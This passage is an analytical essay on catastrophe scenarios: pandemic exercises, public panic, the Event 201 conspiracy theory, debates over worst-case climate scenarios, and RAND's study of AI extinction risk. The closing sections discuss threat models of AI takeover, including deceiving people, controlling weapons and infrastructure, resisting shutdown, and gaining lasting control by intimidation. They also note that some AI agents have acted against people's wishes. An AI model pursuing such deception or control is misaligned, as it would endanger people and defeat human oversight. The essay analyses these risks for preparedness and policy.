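Dark Winter included unequal treatment. A memo to the attorney general mentions widespread reports that officials are isolating poor people and people of colour more often than others, and describes attacks on people who look Middle Eastern. But the exercise sets deaths at a third of all cases, with the same rate for every group. An average is especially misleading for a disease like Covid-19, where most deaths are among old people, because planners who know this can protect care homes first.

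### The panic in the script

In Dark Winter, people riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and millions cause traffic jams as they try to escape the disease. Crowds also riot in Clade X and Event 201. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002), the organisers' review of their exercise, lists among its lessons that the vaccine shortage led to great public anxiety and flight. But the organisers had written that behaviour into the script, so the exercise can't be evidence that people would behave that way.

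The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli had been studying real disasters since the early 1950s. He found that panic, in the sense of people fleeing without regard for others, was rare and brief. It happened mainly when people believed they were trapped, the way out was closing and nobody would help them. Far more often, survivors rescued their neighbours before any official arrived. John Drury and colleagues later found the same among people caught in the 2005 London Underground bombings, most of whom described strangers comforting and helping one another. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess added that officials who expect panic may cause harm, for example by withholding information.

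Most of this research concerns fires, storms and explosions, where neighbours aren't a source of danger. Epidemics could be different, and the historical record is mixed. When smallpox reached New York in 1947, city officials reported vaccinating more than six million people within a month, and most waited calmly in line. But in 1994, hundreds of thousands fled Surat, India, during an outbreak of plague. Fleeing an outbreak is not necessarily irrational, although it can spread the disease.

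In 2020 most people cooperated, often before they had to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare neighbouring parts of the United States with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. In Britain, the health service asked for 250,000 volunteers, and 750,000 people applied within days. Shops ran out of pasta and soap, yet the research company Kantar found that only 3% of pasta buyers bought extraordinary quantities. Many households each buying slightly more than usual could empty the shelves without panic.

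Cooperation had limits, many of them practical. In British surveys between March 2020 and January 2021, only about 43% of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. Those in financial hardship or caring for children were less likely to do so, which suggests that sick pay might have achieved more than threats. Some people attacked Asian neighbours or set fire to phone masts they blamed for the disease. Later, others protested against restrictions and refused vaccines. The exercises were right to include conflict, but they mostly depicted people fighting for protection they couldn't get.

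Nunn seems to have understood the importance of cooperation while playing the president. He said afterwards that no federal force could make 300 million people "take steps they don't want to take".

### How Event 201 became a conspiracy theory

By January 2020, people online were claiming that Event 201 had predicted the new epidemic, or that its hosts had planned it. The Johns Hopkins centre replied that the exercise was not a prediction and that it did not expect the real virus to kill 65 million people. The claim spread anyway, and a widely shared film, *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, repeated it that August. An online post titled *The 2001 Dark Winter Tabletop Exercise* calls even Dark Winter a rehearsal for a "pseudo-pandemic".

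The resemblance between Event 201 and Covid-19 has an ordinary explanation. Experts had expected another coronavirus outbreak because there had already been two, and they ran exercises often enough that one was likely to fall shortly before a real epidemic. The details also differ. Event 201's virus starts on pig farms in Brazil, and the hosts assumed that no vaccine would be ready, which doesn't fit the accusation that they planned to sell one.

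A June 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that 25% of Americans saw at least some truth in the theory that powerful people had planned the outbreak. Pew did not ask about Event 201, so it is unknown how many of them would have believed the theory without the exercise. But the exercise was realistic, with famous hosts and professional news clips, and it gave the theory something that looked like evidence. It may also have made some people less willing to trust the experts involved about vaccines.

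Organisers could reduce this risk by explaining in every clip and document why they chose the disease. Keeping exercises secret is unlikely to work better. The British government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy. By then, many people suspected that ministers had hidden a warning they had failed to act on.

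## Worst-case climate scenarios

Climate researchers disagree about whether they have studied worst cases too little or too much. In August 2022, Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Critics replied that research already relied too heavily on RCP8.5, a scenario with extremely high emissions. In 2026, climate modellers dropped its successor from their newest set of scenarios, but they have not ruled out very high temperatures.

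### The argument of Climate Endgame

Kemp told a reporter that human extinction within a century was highly unlikely because people are so resilient, but that even a 1% chance would be far too high. *Climate Endgame* defines extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population within years or decades, along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. Kemp and colleagues admit that the figure of a quarter is partly arbitrary.

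"Climate Endgame" gives several reasons why researchers neglected worst-case climate outcomes. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C, and many scientists then concentrated on the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C. Climate scientists also tend to avoid dramatic claims for fear of seeming alarmist. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews their work, has to reach consensus, which can make it even more cautious. Complicated dangers are also harder to study than simple ones. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 9% discussed extreme effects on health or wider crises such as famine and war.

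High temperatures are possible even if emissions are moderate. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Very high values are more probable than very low ones. Warming could also release more greenhouse gas, for example from thawing Arctic soil. In one set of simulations, the breakup of certain low clouds that reflect sunlight added about 8°C, though Kemp and colleagues call such effects largely speculative.

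The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" concludes that deep uncertainty is a reason to investigate the worst cases, much as Price argued about AI. Knowing the worst cases could also help governments judge emergency measures, such as cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse, because temperatures would rise rapidly if a war or an economic collapse stopped it.

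### How one disaster could cause another

Kemp and colleagues are particularly concerned about risk cascades, in which one harmful event sets off others. A cyclone might destroy power lines just before a heatwave, and people who survived the storm could then die from the heat without fans or air conditioning. On a larger scale, a poor harvest could raise food prices, governments could ban exports, and hungry people in importing countries could riot or flee. Climate change might also make it harder to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

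"Climate Endgame" names famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other animals as the likely causes of most deaths. It cites an estimate that, in the four regions that grow the most maize, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Such figures need some caution because, as the paper acknowledges, models of climate deaths rarely include the ways people adapt. Paul Ehrlich made a similar omission when he predicted famines in the 1970s but underestimated new high-yielding wheat.

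The proposed remedy is an "integrated catastrophe assessment", which would combine climate science with research on food, finance, disease and war. Researchers would first use existing studies and expert judgement to map how each danger affects the others. They would then test models of real systems, such as those developed to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, against a standard set of catastrophes. This could show which regions would run short of food, or where governments might ban exports. Members of the public would then discuss the results and how to respond.

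An assessment like this would include much that simpler estimates omit. Davidson and Kemp criticise the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that climate change directly causes extinction or collapse at 1 in 1,000. They argue that he actually considered whether heat would make every part of the Earth uninhabitable, which is an easier question. But adding wars and export bans to a model requires guesses about how people behave, and nobody can test the whole chain of events in advance. Kemp and colleagues expect such an assessment to give only rough probabilities, so its main value would be in finding weak points that governments could fix.

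### Had scientists really neglected the worst cases?

*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) agreed that scientists should study such outcomes, but argued that these already received plenty of attention. In the parts of recent IPCC reports on the effects of climate change, RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of scenario mentions. Burgess and colleagues considered both implausible. They thought a realistic high-emissions future would bring 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and reduce the world economy by roughly 2 to 15%. Even in a pessimistic scenario, income per person would more than double in most countries.

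In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that a study can use a high-emissions scenario without examining catastrophe. For instance, a researcher might calculate maize yields under RCP8.5 without asking whether a government could survive a resulting shortage. The two sides were therefore counting different things, and each relied partly on its own members' counts. Burgess and colleagues were right that extreme emissions scenarios were already common in the literature, but Kemp and colleagues had the better argument about collapse, which few researchers had studied directly.

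The economic figures are weak evidence against catastrophe. An average loss of 15% could hide a famine in a poor country, just as the average food supply hid one in Bangladesh in 1974. Some economic models can't show a collapse under any conditions. Davidson and Kemp point out that the most influential one, by the economist William Nordhaus, assumes full employment and rising productivity no matter how hot the world becomes.

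Kemp and colleagues also offered a calculation. They divided the danger into five layers: human emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the layers are largely steps in one chain rather than separate routes to disaster. High emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if the damage were also severe and societies failed to cope. If a catastrophe required bad outcomes in two particular layers, each with an independent 1% chance, its probability would be 1 in 10,000. Kemp and colleagues say the layers are not independent, so neither figure is a real estimate.

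### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

RCP8.5 is one of four Representative Concentration Pathways that scientists published in 2011 so that different teams could run their climate models on the same futures. The number 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, compared with pre-industrial times. In this scenario, the population grows to about 12 billion, clean technology improves slowly, governments adopt no climate policy, and people burn several times as much coal as they do today.

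In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) explains that the old high-end scenarios were always estimates of the worst case. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways with no climate policy, so researchers often used it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Many called it "business as usual", which readers understandably took to mean the most likely future. Yet emissions could have been much lower even without climate policy, for example if coal had become expensive or solar power cheap. Modellers also used RCP8.5 because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural changes in the weather.

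Past emissions seemed to support the label. *Climate Endgame* notes that RCP8.5 matched total emissions to date more closely than the other pathways did. But the pathways differed little in their early years, so this match was no better a guide to 2100 than World3's match with data up to 2020. A high scenario can also come to seem ordinary. *Climate Endgame* describes SSP3-7.0 as "middle-of-the-road", which is the name of a different storyline, SSP2. SSP3-7.0 had the second-highest emissions of the five main scenarios in its generation.

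Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, described the scenarios that will inform the next IPCC assessment. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model:

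| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Central estimate for 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Fourth | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The new High scenario assumes that governments abandon some of their current policies, but its carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are still only about half those of SSP5-8.5. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios that modellers have retired. SSP3-7.0 projects more warming by 2100 than any scenario in the new set, which weakens the estimates in *Climate Endgame* that depend on it.

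The change does not rule out extreme warming. The range for the High scenario reaches 4.4°C, and Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 if present policies continue. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios and call plausibility a subjective judgement. They also assume that climate change does not damage the societies producing the emissions, so that other researchers can estimate the damage separately. This assumption matters most in the High scenario, and because of it the scenarios can't show a society collapsing from the effects of warming.

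Some politicians treated the correction as an admission of failure. In May 2026 President Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" and claimed that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong (Eos, *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*; Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*). His claim was wrong because RCP8.5 was never a forecast, but the scientists and journalists who had presented it as the expected future made the mistake easier to make.

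Only part of the change can be counted as a success for climate warnings. Present policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of this difference to real progress and the rest to the old scenario never having been very likely. Some of the credit for the 0.7°C can go to warnings, along with the engineers and manufacturers who made solar panels and batteries cheaper.

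### Whose world would end?

Another objection concerns the phrase "the end of the world". For people whose societies have survived invasion, slavery or forced removal, collapse may already have happened. In a 2018 article on Indigenous peoples and climate fiction, the philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, argued that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. They have lost land, species they depended on, languages and political independence, much the same losses that other people now fear from climate change.

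In 1838, for example, an armed militia forced about 860 of Whyte's own people, the Potawatomi, to march from Indiana to Kansas, and more than 40 died on the way, most of them children. The survivors had to find food and rebuild their communities in an unfamiliar landscape. Stories in which climate change causes the first great collapse leave this history out. Whyte also objects to stories in which settlers heroically rescue Indigenous people, because such stories let the descendants of colonists avoid asking how their own societies caused the damage.

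Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury developed a related criticism in a 2020 article on "white apocalyptic visions". Their title puts "the", "end" and "the world" in separate quotation marks, because they think people live in many worlds, some of which colonists have already destroyed. In their view, when popular writers describe the apocalypse, they often mean the end of a way of life that mainly benefits white people. Such writers may portray people of colour as helpless victims, or as a threat because of migration and population growth. Ehrlich's description of a crowded Delhi slum fits this criticism well.

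Davidson and Kemp find similar ideas in fiction. In *The Swan Book* (2013), by the Waanyi writer Alexis Wright, Aboriginal people in a climate-damaged future Australia still live under military control. In Tochi Onyebuchi's *Goliath* (2022), wealthy Americans have moved to space colonies, leaving mostly poor and Black people behind on a polluted Earth. Both novels connect a future disaster to injustices readers can already recognise.

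The objection also reveals a problem with defining catastrophe by a share of humanity. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people in the Americas had died by 1600, after European colonisation began. That was around 90% of the region's population but only about 10% of the world's, far short of the quarter in the *Climate Endgame* definition. A smaller nation could lose everyone without noticeably changing the global total. Kemp and colleagues say that researchers should also consider cultural loss, though their thresholds don't measure it.

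Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases to which people in the Americas had little immunity, but war, enslavement and the loss of farmland left survivors less able to recover. An account limited to disease would leave out the people who made the epidemics worse. Climate scenarios have a similar gap when they present "humanity" as both the cause and the victim of warming, since the people who emit most are usually better protected than those who emit least.

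Davidson and Kemp accept much of this criticism but warn against treating climate change as just a continuation of the past. Some of its dangers would be new even to the most vulnerable people. *Climate Endgame* reports that average temperatures last stayed more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels over 2.6 million years ago, long before our species existed. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, which make up only 0.8% of the Earth's land. With high emissions and rapid population growth, that number could reach 2 billion by 2070. A community that has already lost a homeland may be better able to keep its language and institutions when it has to move, but that experience can't make outdoor work safe in deadly heat.

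This reply is convincing about heat and compatible with what Whyte says about history. His objection is a reason for scientists who study global collapse to say which societies would collapse, who would have made them vulnerable and what people who have survived earlier disasters already know, but it is not a reason to stop studying it. *Climate Endgame* partly does this by comparing maps of extreme heat with maps of politically fragile states. But none of its authors listed an institution in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, where many of the people most exposed to extreme heat live. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that their scenarios do not explicitly explore different assumptions about justice.

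### Political conflict and emergency powers

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw argues that movements such as Extinction Rebellion, a protest group founded in Britain, reduce the future to a choice between apocalypse and its prevention. Everyone prefers prevention, so this framing can hide political disagreements, an effect political theorists call depoliticisation. A coal miner, a rich frequent flyer and a farmer on a flooded coast may all want to avoid catastrophe, yet disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

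The criticism is fair when campaigners imply that science alone can settle such questions. But people can agree about a danger and still argue about what to do. Extinction Rebellion has used the slogan "beyond politics", which supports Swyngedouw's point, but it also demanded an assembly of ordinary citizens to decide on climate policy.

Fear of catastrophe can also help governments justify coercion, which Kemp calls the "stomp reflex". Davidson and Kemp give the example of nuclear weapons, which brought greater secrecy to the United States and concentrated power in the president, who can order a launch without asking Congress. They write that emergency measures often outlast the emergency and lead to more deaths in disasters. The effect on deaths is hard to establish, because governments may use their strongest powers in the disasters that were already the deadliest.

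Burgess and colleagues point to the sterilisation and abortion campaigns that followed warnings of overpopulation, and to fascist movements that use environmental fears to oppose immigration. They also mention Sri Lanka, where a sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021 contributed to a farming and economic crisis. Population control is their best example, although India's sterilisation campaign also depended on the suspension of democracy. Sri Lanka is a weaker example because its government was worried about pollution rather than the end of civilisation, and also wanted to save scarce foreign currency.

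Climate warnings have so far led to little emergency rule. Britain's parliament declared a climate emergency in 2019, for example, but the declaration gave ministers no new powers. The risk of emergency rule could grow if heatwaves or food shortages became much worse, because governments would then be responding to an immediate crisis.

Davidson and Kemp suggest a safeguard for each use of catastrophic scenarios. Analysts should include the abuse of emergency powers among the dangers they model. Campaigners should specify that any response has to be democratic, and novelists can explore the consequences of undemocratic responses. Davidson and Kemp also recommend involving more varied groups of people and giving them time to deliberate. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) go further in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, arguing that communities should take part in the research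 itself so that they can develop solutions that suit their needs.

These safeguards are sensible but depend on governments being willing to share power. In 2019 and 2020, France brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A citizens' assembly can reveal disagreement, but it can't stop a government from ignoring the result or declaring an emergency.

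### What a gloomy message changed

Experiments can partly answer whether frightening people about the climate makes them act. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of these methods or to a control group that read a literary text. One method presented facts about climate change in a gloomy style designed to cause negative emotions. Others included writing a letter to someone in a future generation and making climate change feel less distant.

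Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also decided whether to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could earn real trees by doing the dull task of searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

| Outcome | Largest average gain from any method | Effect of the gloomy message |
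|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, 0–100 | 2.3 points, from making it feel closer | Small gain at most |
| Support for climate policy, 0–100 | 2.6 points, from the letter | Small gain at most |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1%, from the gloomy message | The largest gain |
| Trees planted, 0–8 | None | Apparently fewer trees |

The gloomy message had its largest positive effect on sharing a post, which took the least effort, and may have discouraged tree planting, which took the most. One explanation is that sharing a post relieves worry, whereas the dull task involved in tree planting doesn't. Another is that participants were running out of time. The methods that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and three of them were not designed to cause gloom. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each method took, five other methods appeared to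 increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. This adjustment is less reliable than the main comparison, because people who read slowly may differ in other ways.

Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room to raise it. The benefits were largely limited to non-sceptics. Participants also answered immediately after a single message, so the experiment can't show what years of alarming news would do. The results still give campaigners a reason to measure a message's other effects as well as how widely people share it.

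A later experiment of the same type, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. Environmental agencies widely promote this method, which the oil company BP first popularised. A message without apocalyptic content can therefore also fail, even when it gives people a specific number to reduce.

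### Does believing in collapse stop people acting?

The 63-country experiment used a gloomy message that described a serious danger, but it did not test what happens when people believe that collapse is unavoidable. Some groups promote that belief, such as the "deep adaptation" movement in Britain and the "collapsologists" in France. According to Davidson and Kemp, the collapsologists expect small, self-sufficient communities to replace industrial society, and they advise people to prepare by experimenting with new ways of living. People who accept this view may therefore still act, but to survive a collapse rather than to cut emissions.

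Surveys suggest that fatalism and inaction often go together. In a 2019 study of Americans, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found that people who thought humans could not or would not solve climate change were less likely to support climate policies or take political action. People who doubted that enough was being done, but still thought action could help, were more likely to do both. Surveys like this can't show whether believing that nothing works discourages people from acting, or whether people who don't want to act find the belief convenient.

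The belief is common among young people. A 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries found that more than half agreed that "humanity is doomed". Burgess and colleagues cite its findings that 45% said thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives and 40% were hesitant to have children. They suggest that catastrophic messages may be contributing to poor mental health. But the survey did not compare people who had seen such messages with people who hadn't, and many respondents also felt that their governments had betrayed them, a cause of distress that reassuring messages would not remove.

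A better test would randomly assign people to read that collapse is certain, that it is possible but preventable, or nothing about collapse, and then track their actions for several months. Without such evidence, the claim that doomism causes inaction is plausible but unproven.

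## RAND's test of whether AI could cause human extinction

Most researchers who study climate collapse expect that some people would survive it, but many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something equally bad. These percentages don't show how AI could kill everyone. Three researchers at RAND, the institute where Herman Kahn wrote his war scenarios, tried to work that out in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025.

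### Working backwards from extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from human extinction and asked what could cause it. Scenario writers more often start from the present and stop when the disaster seems bad enough. Starting from extinction is stricter because the researchers have to explain how the last survivors would die, not just the first victims. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team ignored any catastrophe short of extinction. They also considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

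The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to kill them all. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for it, because the team examined only three routes to extinction and there may be others. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that is merely possible isn't enough.

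Even so, the test has an advantage over most apocalyptic scenarios, because the researchers said what would change their minds. Vermeer also admits that they began as sceptics. He doubts that estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100, which often range from 0 to 10%, are much use to policymakers.

### Three routes and four capabilities

The table gives the main obstacle to each route and the report's verdicts, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

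| Route | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and live too far apart | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Production on an industrial scale would be hard to hide | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

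Vermeer argues that some people would survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, which fits the estimates of nuclear famine. Climate manipulation came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that much stronger greenhouse gases could. They called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They kept the hypothesis only because they couldn't establish what an AI would contribute. The report is therefore less reassuring than the headline of Vermeer's article, which suggests that a little mathematics makes extinction look difficult.

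The team also concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of important physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plan;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

If an AI killed most people quickly, power stations and data centres would soon stop working, and the AI would stop with them while some people were still alive. Before attacking, it would therefore need machines that could replace its human maintainers. Such machines may become more common. According to a RAND paper on robotics, a software update could be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

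Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Some AI agents have recently acted against people's wishes, but systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown to cause a loss of control. RAND's list of capabilities is useful because governments can act on each one, for example by keeping AI out of nuclear command or inspecting chemical plants.

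The requirement that an AI must aim at extinction is less well supported. *Extinction of the human species* describes an AI that changes the environment on a huge scale for some other purpose, indifferent to whether people survive. People have wiped out many species this way by clearing forests for farmland. Vermeer and his colleagues make a good case that the three routes they studied require intent, because an attacker would have to pursue the survivors, but they haven't shown that every route does.

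### What could 820,000 survivors do?

Vermeer's best-known argument is a short calculation. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The number left is

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000.

He thinks that a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity. Although that is barely higher than 99.99%, it requires the deaths of 816,000 of the last 820,000 people, many of whom would be avoiding strangers. In 1918, American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people.

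Research on minimum populations broadly supports Vermeer's figure of a few thousand, but not as a precise limit. Small populations are vulnerable to inbreeding, and a bad winter or an unlucky run of births can wipe them out. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) collected estimates of the smallest population likely to persist for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200, but the estimates varied so widely that other biologists rejected any single number for all species.

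Human history also gives no single minimum population for survival. Perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British colonists arrived. Their ancestors had survived there for thousands of years after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, and they could make everything they needed from what was around them. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which had at most a few thousand people, disappeared in the fifteenth century. They had relied on Europe for iron and some of their timber, and the climate was getting colder.

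Where the survivors live also matters. If a disease spared only Solomon Islands, the country's roughly 820,000 people would still have their families, neighbours, gardens and fishing boats. If it instead spared one person in 10,000 at random worldwide, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, perhaps 24 of them women aged 15 to 49. Only about one in 20 villages of 500 people would have any survivors. People in a large city might find one another but have no farmland, and a surviving farmer might be the only person alive for many miles.

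Whether a given number of survivors could recover would depend partly on what the disaster left them able to produce. A disease leaves buildings, tools, seeds and books intact, so survivors inherit far more than they can use. In a 2020 analysis, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that left about 800,000 people alive and also damaged infrastructure and the climate. She thought extinction within a generation was fairly unlikely, partly because stored food would last a small population much longer. Her argument is weaker for extreme heating, which could last for centuries and keep reducing the land where crops can grow.

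Timothy Maher and Seth Baum (2013) emphasise that survivors may live in isolated communities without trade and have to rebuild with what they have. Spare parts would run out, and a community of 100 is unlikely to include people who can make steel, antibiotics and electric motors. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) expects civilisation would probably recover even from very severe losses, but he worries that a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first because people have already burned much of the easiest coal to dig up.

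These are judgements, because humanity has never lost 99.99% of its population. Vermeer and his colleagues acknowledge that a small remaining population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species* nevertheless describes total extinction as very hard to cause, even with several threats combined. Governments can make it harder still by storing seeds and simple tools in self-sufficient places, which would also help after a smaller disaster.

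### Would an AI have to kill everyone at once?

A month after the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that warns the public about such dangers, published a rebuttal, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The organisation mainly argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but use enough force to make further resistance seem pointless. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands soon surrendered. An AI that had gained lasting control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

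This is a serious objection to the RAND calculation, which assumes that survivors are free to hide and rebuild. A ruler in permanent control could prevent both, and could cause extinction without killing anyone. If it limited every couple to one child, each generation would be about half as large as the one before. The population would fall from 8.2 billion to about a million after 13 generations, or roughly 400 years, and no one would be left after 33. Keeping the plan secret, a major obstacle in the RAND scenarios, would also matter less, because people who discovered it could not stop it.

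The history of the Netherlands after the surrender supports the part of the argument that says control makes mass killing easier. The occupiers used population registers and the cooperation of Dutch officials to find Jewish residents, and murdered about three-quarters of them. But the German victory also depended on an army that had already invaded the country. The Dutch government escaped to London, and Allied forces ended the occupation after five years. Rotterdam is therefore good evidence that a few deaths can produce a surrender, but it gives little support to the idea that an AI without an army could obtain one or that its control would last.

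The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate the media or steal money and hire people to work for it, but concedes that this is speculation. One reader replied that the rebuttal had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. Another asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. Both complaints are reasonable. The rebuttal shows that lasting control would make extinction much easier, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to gain such control or why it would then choose to cause human extinction.

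The Observatory also objects that nobody can predict the plans of something far more intelligent than people. It is right that a list of three routes can't be complete. But if the possibility of an unknown method is always reason enough to dismiss the evidence, then no evidence about weapons, factories or survivors could count against the danger. The objection is a reason to be cautious about RAND's result, but it isn't evidence for the opposite result. The Observatory also says in its rebuttal that RAND found extinction highly unlikely by all three routes, which doesn't match RAND's verdict on climate manipulation.

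The two sides also disagree about policy. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. These measures make sense because they would help even if AI never attacked anyone. He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, arguing that this makes sense only for people who care little about AI's benefits. But someone can value the benefits highly and still accept a delay to reduce the risk. To judge whether a delay is worthwhile, people would need some idea of how likely disaster is, which the report was not designed to provide.

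### Disasters that a test for extinction leaves out

If 820,000 people survived and about 8.2 billion died, the AI would have failed by the standard of the RAND test. That standard suits the question the team asked, but a government that planned only for extinction would neglect almost every catastrophe it might have to manage. The test also leaves out permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive.

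Other work at RAND covers some of these cases. RAND (2024) assessed global catastrophes and existential risks for the US government, with AI among six hazards. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which an AI controls robots, drones, and power and water supplies. The participants prioritised analysing AI and cyberattacks quickly, making infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan before a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treated loss of control as an emergency that governments and developers can prepare for.

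These studies still concern events that people would notice. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that would kill humanity or permanently reduce its prospects, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken societies until another shock causes a collapse they can't recover from.

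Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with an imaginary 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make any new problem worse. If the electricity fails in a large city, officials announce where to find clean water, but many residents assume the message is fake, and the government has too little money to repair the grid quickly. The blackout, which an earlier generation would have survived easily, could then disrupt hospitals, banks and food supplies.

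Her account connects two groups that often argue with each other, people worried about extinction and people worried about the harm AI does now. If present harms weaken society, reducing them also reduces the danger of collapse. Her account also resembles the "boring apocalypses" of Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), who add that people create some vulnerabilities while pursuing other benefits. For example, a hospital that replaces its paper records with an online system may save money but become vulnerable to network failures.

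Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* similarly compares AI to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that comparing it to an attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking.

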